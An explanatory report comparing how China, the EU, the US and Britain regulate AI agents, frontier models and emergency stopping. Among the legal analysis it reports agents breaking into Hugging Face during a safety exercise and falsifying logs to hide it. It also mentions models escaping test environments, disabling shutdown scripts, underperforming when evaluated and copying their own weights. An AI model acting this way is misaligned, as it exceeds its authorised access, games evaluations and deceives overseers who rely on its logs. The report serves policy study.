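The two texts are easy to mix up because the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT signed both, and lawyers often discuss them together. In *China's new AI rules*, for example, Zhao calls July 2026 a milestone and groups the agent policy with the ethics and companion rules as three developments China had introduced. A reader could easily conclude that all three date from July. A company that makes this mistake may spend money avoiding fines that don't exist and overlook the statutes that do apply to its agent.

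### What the Opinions can achieve without penalties

Officials can still use the Opinions in several ways, most directly to interpret vague duties in binding law. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires measures against intrusion but doesn't specify what those measures are for an agent. As with the voluntary guides, a provincial official could treat the behavioural guardrails in the Opinions as a normal precaution, but would impose any penalty under the Cybersecurity Law.

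Officials who review filings could also ask how a product separates the user's decisions from the agent's. The Opinions don't entitle them to an answer, but a company waiting for its filing number is unlikely to argue and may well add a confirmation step to avoid further questions. There is no public evidence yet that reviewers routinely ask this.

Local governments also have reason to pay attention because, in the final part of the Opinions, the agencies promise indicators for evaluating the development of agents, along with monitoring and regular adjustments. Local officials who expect to be compared will probably start pilot projects. Whether they also take the safety articles seriously depends on what the indicators measure. Counting only the number of agents in use would reward fast adoption.

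Government buyers can turn advice into contract terms. Article 36 encourages public tenders and competitions for customized agents. Shanghai Government Procurement published one tender with a budget of about 66 million yuan for agents and knowledge bases that city departments would share. The work is due to run until the end of 2027 and builds on a language model platform the city already operates. If a buyer like this requires complete logs and human approval before an agent submits a decision, the supplier has to provide them or lose the contract.

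The central government can spread such terms further. In October 2025 the CAC and the NDRC issued guidelines on the use of large models in government. The guidelines urge lower-level governments to use the same systems as the levels above them, according to CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). A requirement in one provincial contract could then apply in many towns. But the guidelines don't specify how officials should choose a model, so a careless choice would spread too.

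### How much leverage filing provides

The filing requirement may give Chinese regulators more power over AI providers than the fines do, which look weak on paper. Suppose a companion app expects 500,000 subscribers at 20 yuan a month. Each month that filing delays the launch would cost it 10 million yuan in revenue, or 50 times the highest fine in the Companion Measures. Its investors will also worry that a competitor may launch first. Such a provider will usually make the changes officials suggest, even if no rule requires them.

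The legal status of filing may strengthen this effect. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a departmental rule can't create a licence, so officially the CAC only registers documents. A company can challenge a licence refusal in court, but it has no clear decision to challenge if its filing is returned with more questions. Companies also have reason to stay on good terms with the regulator because they must deal with it again for annual reviews and new functions.

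The argument is persuasive for consumer chatbots, where a company must complete filing to do business. It also helps explain why the April warnings to three ByteDance apps could matter even without a fine, because ByteDance needs the CAC's cooperation for its next product.

Filing is much less useful for the risks that agents create. Reviewers mainly look at content, and a developer that uses someone else's filed model may only need to register. An agent can also change after the review. Its developer might later connect it to a payment service or a company's file server, and each new connection adds risks that the test questions didn't cover. Officials could extend the tests to tools and permissions, but they would need staff who can assess these, and filing would take longer.

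Internal use is a larger gap. The generative AI measures exclude research and development that is not open to the public, so a laboratory can train and test a powerful model for months without filing. The incidents that worry regulators most, in which models escape from test environments, can happen during this period. The ethics review covers part of this period, but the developer's own committee does most of the reviewing, and it is less independent than a regulator.

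Open-weight releases also weaken the CAC's position. A developer that publishes its weights is not necessarily offering a service, and someone who runs a copy privately doesn't have to file. The CAC still has influence over companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek because they also run public chatbots in China. It could use that influence to ask for safeguards, but only before a release, because suspending a filing doesn't affect downloaded copies.

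The planned mandatory standard could make filing more useful, because reviewers could then check agents against binding technical requirements. If, as reported, the standard focuses on services for the public, it would do little about the trading company's office agent. Under the present rules, that company can install an agent, connect it to its bank account and use it for years without filing anything. The authorities might first hear of the agent when the company reports an incident.

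## Proposals for a general AI law

The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but no official bill is public. The detailed proposals come from legal scholars, four groups of whom have published drafts. Chinese ministries already write AI rules quickly, so a general law would matter most where a ministry lacks the power to act.

### What a statute could add

Emergency stopping is the clearest case. Under the present rules, an order to stop a service is mainly a penalty, so officials must first establish a violation. To halt a dangerous system before that, for instance by sealing a company's servers, they need a power to take compulsory measures. Under the Administrative Compulsion Law, a departmental rule can't create this power; that takes a statute or, within limits, a State Council regulation.

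Existing emergency powers are poorly suited to AI. The Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in an area during a major security emergency, with the State Council's approval, but restricting a whole area's communications is a crude way to stop one company's agent. Courts have a more precise power. Under the Supreme People's Court's opinions of 7 September 2026, which Mondaq reproduces, a judge can order a generative AI provider to stop a service that someone is using to violate a person's privacy, likeness or reputation, if delay would cause harm that is hard to repair. Such an order can help the victim of a face-swapped video, but not a company whose agent is emailing its customer list to a stranger.

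Liability for agents' actions is another gap. National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* points out that the court issued its opinions on the express premise that China has no dedicated AI law. The judges could therefore only interpret existing statutes. When deciding fault, courts should consider how autonomous the system was, what the developer did to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control the result. In the case of the agent that broke into a competitor's website for a price list, the employee can argue that she did not foresee the break-in, and the developer can argue that it had no control over her instruction.

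The court gave victims some help with evidence by letting judges draw an adverse inference when the party that holds the key electronic data refuses without good reason to produce it. The opinions also apply product liability to AI in physical goods, so a robot's maker may be liable without fault, while a company that offers the same agent online is liable only if it is at fault. Only a statute could remove that difference or presume the developer at fault whenever an agent exceeds its authorization.

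Pan Jingui, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, thinks developers can no longer defend themselves by calling their technology neutral, because they choose the training data, design the model and filter its output. He was speaking to Procuratorate Daily about generated content, for its article *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026). His argument applies less well to agents, because the customer often decides which accounts and tools the agent can use.

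A general law could also give the state a right to examine powerful models before release. At present, filing covers services for the public, and the developer's own committee mostly handles the ethics review. Delo's opinion article *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* claims that the government has sent CAC and NDRC representatives to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. It also says that many of the best technical experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's models or internal logs. The law could create that right of access and specify which agency holds it.

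### The scholars' drafts

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) published the earliest draft of a general AI law in 2023, and a group at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) followed in 2024. Both drafts are about 30 pages long and cover the field broadly. Nanjing University's law school released a third on 9 April 2026. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, it has only 13 pages because its drafters wanted a "basic law" that states principles and leaves the detail to other rules.

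The groups sort risks differently. The CASS scholars propose a negative list. Developers would need a permit for anything on the list and would face lighter supervision for anything else. A departmental rule couldn't create such a permit. The CUPL draft imposes heavier duties for "critical AI", such as AI in critical infrastructure. Article 25 of the Nanjing scholars' proposal would ban some uses, and Article 26 defines high-risk activities.

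The Nanjing bans cover:

- harm to national security, and terrorism;
- serious violations of human dignity;
- unlawful discrimination or surveillance on a large scale;
- manipulation of minors.

These are all things people do with AI. None of them is a good fit for a model that writes ransomware for a petty criminal or one that disables its own shutdown script.

Article 26 is more useful for agents. It covers activities that affect life, safety or major property, as well as AI used in employment, finance and healthcare. An agent that screens job applicants, whose status is uncertain under the Opinions of May 2026, would clearly be high-risk. The office agent that pays invoices would be a borderline case, and its classification might depend on the size of the payments. The article also covers systems capable of "automated decision-making" or "cross-border diffusion" if they may trigger systemic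 risk. That could include a powerful open-weight model, although systemic risk would still need to be defined.

Articles 29 to 36 divide duties among developers, providers, deployers and users. A deployer is an organization that puts a system into use, such as the trading company, so such a law could cover internal agents that the generative AI measures leave out. Articles 37 to 42 give rights to people affected by AI. The Opinions protect users, so they offer very little to, for example, a rejected job applicant who never authorized the agent that screened her.

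The most far-reaching proposal for emergencies is in an essay by Zhou Hui, who led the CASS draft. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou wants the State Council to have authority to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. He cites scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and insists on strict conditions for using the power, to prevent abuse. This "safety valve" could also halt work on a model still in the laboratory, which a recall or a ban on sales could not. But Zhou presents it as a further measure after a comprehensive law has passed, so that law alone would not give the State Council this power.

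The short Nanjing format could keep fines low, because Article 2 leaves detail to instruments such as departmental rules, which can carry only small fines. Unless the basic law itself contained larger fines, companies would face much the same amounts as they do now. Chen Kun, the lead author, wants three more statutes alongside the basic law, on risk regulation, promoting innovation and the public sector's use of AI. The risk statute could set heavier fines and create emergency powers, but China would have to pass two laws to get them.

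By contrast, the CASS permit system would give officials leverage before any violation, because they could refuse the permit. It would also cause delays, even for a developer who had done nothing dangerous and whose product was on the list by mistake.

Companies' complaints about delay seem to have influenced the newest draft, which four institutes led by Zhejiang University's law school published in October 2026. Caixin reports that the draft responds to objections about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. It also covers the use of artists' work for training and liability for a model's errors.

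### Whether to legislate now

Two articles in Chinese state media in April 2026 argued against a general law at this stage. One said that "conditions are not ripe" for unified national legislation, and the other said that a systematic AI law was "not advisable". Their main reason was that such a law would be too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, had similarly warned in People's Daily in January that trying to write perfect rules early could stifle the technology.

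Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS law institute, gave a fuller version of this view in July in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). He favours rules for separate fields first and a unified law once the time is right. He argues that AI in a hospital differs so much from AI in a factory that a single law for both could end up as empty principles. Court cases and local legislation can provide experience in the meantime. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state magazine Liaowang, also treats local AI laws as a trial run for national rules.

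Zhi says lawmakers need to understand how the technology develops, how industries use it, and how existing regulation works in practice before they write a general law. These conditions are reasonable, but nobody can say when they are met. Lawmakers will keep having the same doubts as new models appear, so the argument could justify waiting in 2030 as easily as in 2026.

Zhou, who works at the same institute, rejects developing AI first and regulating it later. He considers the present rules fragmented, poorly coordinated and weakly implemented, with unclear authority, and says systemic risks require early intervention. He also expects an AI law to give China more influence over international rules, but acknowledges that Chinese jurists have not agreed on whether the country needs a comprehensive law now.

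Both sides face what philosophers of technology call the Collingridge dilemma. A government can intervene easily early on, but it doesn't yet know what will go wrong. By the time it does, the technology is widespread and hard to change. Procuratorate Daily describes an early consensus among scholars that China should neither expect one law to settle everything nor let the technology develop unchecked.

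Rigidity is a strong objection to putting technical detail in a statute. A statute that fixed a computing threshold or prescribed a test for agents might be out of date within a year, and amending it would take longer than revising a standard. The objection is much weaker against rules on who may order a stop, who pays for damage and who may inspect a model. The Criminal Law's computer offences have lasted well because they apply regardless of the tool the offender used.

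The two CASS scholars also disagree less than they first appear to. Within three to five years, Zhi wants filing and safety assessment to move from departmental rules into higher-ranking law, and clearer liability for developers, providers and users, but he doubts that one statute should do all this soon. Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside him, would concentrate on a framework that settles which authority decides what, and by which procedure. A short law of that kind would avoid most of the rigidity problem, provided it also contained the emergency powers and penalties that ministries can't create for themselves.

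### What officials have announced

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. The 2025 plan dropped it in favour of advancing "legislation for the sound development" of AI, as Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law quoted by Geopolitechs, pointed out.

Under the more ambitious 2026 plan, published on 11 May, the State Council intends to accelerate "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. It will also speed up legislative work on data, computing power, algorithms, supply-chain security and major applications, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). Global Times reports that Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng called the comprehensive legislation a priority for the year.

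The legislature's own plan, released the same day, was more cautious. According to the wording quoted by Legal Daily, the relevant bodies should proceed with research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will schedule deliberation "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议). Since the legislature has to pass any statute, its plan is probably the better guide to timing.

The five-year plan for digital development, which runs to 2030, promises broader AI legislation and, separately, specific rules for agents, smart devices and human-like services. According to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*, the planners also want standards for agents' identity codes but have not settled how an agent would prove its authority to act for a user. They aim to raise the adoption rate of smart devices and agents from 40 per cent in 2025 to more than 90 per cent by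 2030, but do not explain how they calculate the rate. If the rules for agents take as long as the AI law has, most of that growth will happen before the rules are in place.

The NDRC has made the most recent promises. On 31 July its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said the legislative process for an AI law would speed up (Tang, 2026, *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1*). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, spoke of "basic, comprehensive" legislation that would form the main structure of China's AI law. He also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI, from development to operation (Báo Mới, *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*).

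Wang paired these promises with concessions to industry. Companies would get transition periods and guidance, and regulators would set up sandboxes for individual sectors. The authorities would regularly review the rules and revise outdated provisions, which partly answers the objection about rigidity. In return, developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Phoenix, a Hong Kong-based media group, included these details in *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). It suggested that the result was among the world's most comprehensive AI safety frameworks, which is hard to judge before there is a text.

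The disclosure duty could be the most important part for agents. If it covers risks as well as incidents, laboratories might have to report near misses in testing, which the current incident-reporting rules don't cover. But it is unclear from Wang's reported remarks who would receive the reports, how soon companies would have to file them, and what would happen to a company that failed to report. It is also unclear whether the duty would appear in the general law, in a standard such as the planned mandatory one for agents, or elsewhere.

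| Document or statement | Date | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| State Council legislative plan | 11 May 2026 | Promise to accelerate comprehensive legislation |
| Standing Committee legislative plan | 11 May 2026 | Preparatory project, with no date for deliberation |
| Five-year digital plan | Covers 2026–2030 | Promise of AI legislation and rules for agents |
| NDRC statements | 31 July and 3 November 2026 | Promises, with no text |
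| CASS, CUPL, Nanjing and Zhejiang drafts | 2023–2026 | Full texts by scholars, with no official status |
| National Data Administration's opinions on data and AI | Reported 27 November 2026 | Official draft for comment, but a policy document |
| Official AI bill | None | No published text |

Legal 500 found no official draft of the AI law in its survey, and Caixin's November report on Wang's announcement mentions none. Drafting may well be under way inside the government, since both plans call for it.

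The National Data Administration's text is much narrower than an AI law, but a future bill could borrow its approach to liability. Under the text, AI companies should set up emergency procedures and complaint channels and take reasonable measures against illegal output, etnet reports. A company that has obeyed the law and taken these measures could cite this as grounds for reducing or avoiding liability. A similar clause for agents would reward a developer that had tested its stop mechanism before release. It would also leave more victims without compensation, unless lawmakers made someone else pay.

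## Comparison with European, American and British rules

If the trading company moved its office agent from Shanghai to Paris, San Francisco or London, it would find few new rules on what the agent may do. None of the three jurisdictions has a binding law written for agents. The European Union regulates AI systems by their use and the largest models by their capability. California and New York regulate the companies that develop the largest models. Britain relies on older statutes and on tests that developers agree to.

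### The main texts and their force

The EU's AI Act, a statute that binds companies directly, is the closest foreign equivalent to the general law that China has not yet passed. Many of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for hiring, credit and similar uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

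The Act's rules on general-purpose models are further along. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, have the heaviest duties. They must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call it a "voluntary tool" (statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The Code resembles China's recommended standard for generative AI services in that a company may ignore the text but must still meet the legal duty behind it.

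The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows the Californian law. Illinois' SB 315 deals with audits, which check whether companies follow their published frameworks. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so these statutes may not all survive in their present form.

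China's largest known training runs are above the European threshold but below the Californian one. If a Chinese company offers one of the resulting models in Europe, it has to assess the model's systemic risks, but it has no duties under California's SB 53.

At the US federal level, the leaders of six major technology companies have signed a voluntary accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Chinese counterpart, the November convention on agents, is also a pledge that carries no fines.

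Britain has no frontier AI statute. The government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and publishes some of its findings. It can't force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release.

| | China | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
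|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | Division of decisions in the Opinions (policy document); Companion Measures for human-like services (binding) | Human oversight of high-risk systems (binding from December 2027) | No statute on agents; California bars one defence based on AI autonomy (binding) | No statute on agents; general data and consumer law (binding) |
| Malicious code | Criminal Law (binding); export ban on AI tools (draft) | National criminal laws (binding); assessment of cyber offence under the Code (voluntary route to a binding duty) | Federal computer crime law (binding); assessment of catastrophic cyberattacks in California (binding) | Computer Misuse Act (binding) |
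| Loss of control | Safety Framework 3.0 (advisory) | Systemic-risk duties (binding); details in the Code (voluntary) | Incident reports in California (binding) | Government tests (by agreement) |
| Emergency stopping | Exit from companion chatbots (binding); circuit breakers (pledge) | "Stop" button for high-risk systems (binding from December 2027) | No general duty | No general duty |
| Enforcement | Filing, suspension and fines | Evaluation, recall and fines for model providers | Civil penalties in the states | Existing regulators and courts |

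### Agent behaviour

Under Article 6 of the Opinions, developers should ensure that agents "do not exceed the scope of user authorization", in Geopolitechs' translation. Article 14 of the AI Act instead concerns the people who supervise a system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of a high-risk system must enable them to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The requirement on automation bias addresses the same problem as the Mondaq lawyer's warning about mechanical consent, but it will be a legal duty.

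The AI Act doesn't separate decisions reserved for people from those a system may take alone. However, it requires oversight to match a system's "risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a more autonomous agent needs stronger oversight. The tiers in China's Opinions depend on the setting and the possible effects. The status of the agent that screens job applicants is uncertain under the Opinions, while the AI Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses. The office agent that pays invoices is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, and it falls in the lighter tier in China.

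The applicant already has some protection under data law in both the EU and China. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person, and China's Personal Information Protection Law gives people a similar right to refuse such decisions. Both provisions are binding, but they may not protect the applicant once a recruiter approves the agent's choice, even if the recruiter barely looked at it.

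The United States relies mainly on ordinary contract and liability law to govern AI agents. Nearly every state has adopted a 1999 model law under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A shopping agent can therefore bind its owner to an order. In California, since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that it took reasonable care. China's Supreme People's Court has reached a related position through its interpretation of fault, but no Chinese statute has an equivalent rule.

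### Malicious code

All four systems punish people who break into computers or spread destructive programs, whether or not they used AI. The Chinese offences require intent. In Britain, recklessness can be enough for the offence of impairing a computer, but prosecutors must also prove that the person knew the act was unauthorized. The employee whose agent broke into a competitor's website would therefore probably not be convicted in Britain either. British law is stricter on suppliers, because it is an offence to supply a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" for a computer crime. The Chinese offence for general-purpose programs requires that the supplier knew of the buyer's plans.

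The larger difference is that the EU Code requires providers to assess and limit the risk of cyber offence before anyone misuses their models, while Chinese law has no comparable duty. CSET lists four risks that providers must always assess under the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must add safeguards and reassess the model until the risk is acceptable.

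The European duty applies only to models with systemic risk. Many of the open-source coding models that CAICT tested in 2025 probably did not meet that condition, even though they often produced working attack code.

California's threshold is higher still. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. One way a model can cause this is through a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition covers an agent that attacks without being asked, a case Chinese criminal law handles badly, but only if the harm is on that scale, so the agent that copied a price list would fall far below the threshold.

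China's draft rules on exports have an American precedent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that the Chinese ministries proposed in October 2026. The American rule did not cover open-weight models, whereas the Chinese draft would give their developers an automatic licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the American rule.

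### Loss of control

In the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That covers most of what Chinese authors call loss of human control, and some operational failures. Its glossary is more specific about deception, which includes a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". Version 3.0 of China's Safety Framework describes almost the same behaviour in its box of industry cases. European and Chinese drafters agree surprisingly closely on what to look for, and differ mainly in what a company must do about it.

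A company that signs the Code undertakes to report serious incidents during the whole life of a model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* sets these deadlines for the first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage;
- ten days for a death;
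- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Where China's rule applies, the deadline is much shorter, at one to four hours for network operators. But that rule covers harm to networks and data, so a company may not have to report a model that copied itself to another of the company's own servers. Under the Code, transferring weights from secure storage could count as a breach even without an outside victim. A full report under the Code also includes information that would help other developers, such as the root cause and any related patterns, including data on near misses. A near miss on its own does not have to be reported.

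California's SB 53 requires less. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", so a model that escapes without hurting anyone doesn't meet it. Theft of model weights counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline.

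SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets round oversight, and to send summaries to the state of California. Chinese filing does not cover this internal use, and a Chinese company's ethics committee sends no such regular summaries to the government.

Britain contributes evidence, such as the AI Security Institute's test of Kimi K3. Testers can run Kimi K3 without the developer's permission because it is an open-weight model, but they need the company's cooperation to test an unreleased American model. British law does not require the developer to fix what the institute finds in either case.

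### Emergency stopping

Article 14 of the EU AI Act has the clearest stop requirement in the four jurisdictions. People who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". For an agent that manages a hospital's drug orders, a safe state would presumably mean that staff can see which orders have gone through. The article leaves such details to standards and providers, and its requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

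China's binding counterpart to the stop button in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the duty to let users of companion chatbots leave promptly. This duty already applies, but it covers a much narrower group of products than Article 14. Article 2 of the Opinions goes further than the stop button requirement because it also covers recovery, but it carries no penalty.

The AI Act will also require a business using a high-risk system to suspend it, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if the business has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. China's incident-reporting rules contain no duty to suspend a system. The Act will also require the business to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, the same minimum that China's Cybersecurity Law sets for network logs.

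No American law contains a general emergency-stop duty for AI. California came closest with SB 1047, which would have required developers to build "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a very large and expensive model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53, its much lighter successor, left the duty out. SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered only models and copies under the developer's control, so it would not have applied to open-weight copies run by others. Britain has no equivalent in force.

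### Enforcement powers

On paper, the European Commission has broad powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents (European Commission, *Article 91*). Its AI Office can evaluate a model through an API or its source code, and can use independent experts to do so (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission may then ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*). The text uses "request", but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

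No published Chinese rule gives a regulator as detailed a right to examine a frontier model's internals as the European Commission has. In practice, filing gives the CAC leverage before launch, whereas European providers of general-purpose models don't need approval before release. The Commission's approach is probably better for obtaining technical evidence, and the Chinese approach is probably better for acting quickly.

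The maximum fines differ greatly. For a model provider with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the European maximum would be 600 million euros, or 3 per cent. California can impose up to a million dollars for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, and New York up to three million for repeat violations. The highest fine under China's Cybersecurity Law is 10 million yuan, about 1.4 million dollars. A serious breach of China's data law can cost a company 5 per cent of its turnover, but only if it misused personal information.

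Europe's enforcement powers are only months old, and its rules for high-risk AI do not yet apply. China has already acted against many AI services, but none of the reported cases was about a mistake an agent made on its own.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, concluded in its August 2026 investigation that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the exercise was scored. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because the more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Straits Times.

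OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report anything, because nobody was hurt. The falsified logs might count as deception, since the exercise tested cyber skills and not honesty, but a regulator would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks fits the case better, but a company could dispute that it applies to an unreleased model, because the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. If the agents had run on a Chinese company's servers, the intrusion would have broken the Cybersecurity Law unless the company could show that it was not at fault. The company would also have had to report the incident within four hours if it was serious enough to meet the reporting grade. Britain has no AI-specific reporting duty.

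Australia later reported another case, saying that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

The companies stopped some of their work without an order from a public authority. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and announced a wider pause in September after further incidents. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). None of the four systems clearly allows a regulator to order such a pause for AI safety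 reasons while a model is still in the laboratory. The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model concerns its availability on the market. Zhou Hui has proposed a "safety valve" for China, but only in an essay.

Decisions of this kind therefore depend largely on developers' own safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and promise safeguards for models that reach them. The practice began partly because the UK government encouraged companies to publish their policies before the first AI Safety Summit, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes. California has since required large developers to publish their frameworks, much as Chinese drafters turn advice into rules. The EU Code goes further, because its signatories base decisions about development, release and use on whether systemic risks are acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice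 Advances AI Safety* points out that the Code also calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators".

The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American organization that campaigns on extreme risks, compared company policies with the Code. It named frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Chinese developers can use the framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI as a template, but it doesn't commit them to anything.

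A company can also weaken its own framework. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and that it would now continue if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and explain such a change but doesn't forbid it.

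### Whether China is stricter on agents

The case for this claim is that China has issued far more official documents specifically about agents. It has an official definition of agents, identity codes for them, a network-access test for phones with built-in agents, and a planned mandatory standard. Some highly autonomous systems also need two ethics reviews. The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents.

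Much of this evidence is weaker once each document's legal force is clear. In its report on Chinese preparations for loss of control, The Straits Times wrote that the May guidelines "require" developers to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour, but those guidelines are the Opinions, which bind no private company. The comparable binding text in Europe is Article 14, which will require a stop mechanism and effective human oversight in high-risk uses, with large fines for breaches.

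China is currently stricter on companion chatbots, public services that must file, and devices with preinstalled agents. It is not clearly stricter than the EU on agents that a company runs internally, because companies in both places must secure their networks and protect personal data.

This comparison could change at the end of 2027. The EU's rules on AI in hiring, credit and other listed uses start on 2 December 2027, and the drafters of China's mandatory standard have until late that month to finish technical review. If the standard keeps its reported focus on products offered to the public, China may be stricter on consumer agents, and the EU on agents that make decisions about people's jobs or loans.

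### Whether Western rules take catastrophic risk more seriously

Geopolitechs observes that many American discussions centre on catastrophic risk, while the Opinions do not. American experts worry more about agents that get round resource limits, trade online by themselves or acquire resources through grey markets. Binding law partly supports this claim. The EU requires providers of the largest models to assess systemic risks, and a California statute uses the term "catastrophic risk". China refers to AI escaping human control only in advisory texts and speeches.

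But Western governments differ greatly. The American federal government has only the voluntary accord, and Britain has no statute. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The same report describes two warnings that are stronger than anything in federal law: a November essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on humanity losing control, and a Democratic congresswoman's call for a pause in advanced AI development.

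Even California's law, SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. A developer can comply by openly describing a weak safety plan, following it and reporting its incidents. Version 3.0 of the Safety Framework describes in more detail than SB 53 how models might disable shutdown scripts or hide their abilities. Xi Jinping has also called for AI to remain under human control.

The claim is therefore right about binding duties in the EU and, to a lesser extent, California. But it misdescribes what officials worry about, and it doesn't hold for the US federal or British governments.

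### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026 Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to talk about AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the American account of the visit. The statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the two governments gave the talks different names. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said the purpose was to exchange views on "risks and benefits". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not use it in its own announcement.

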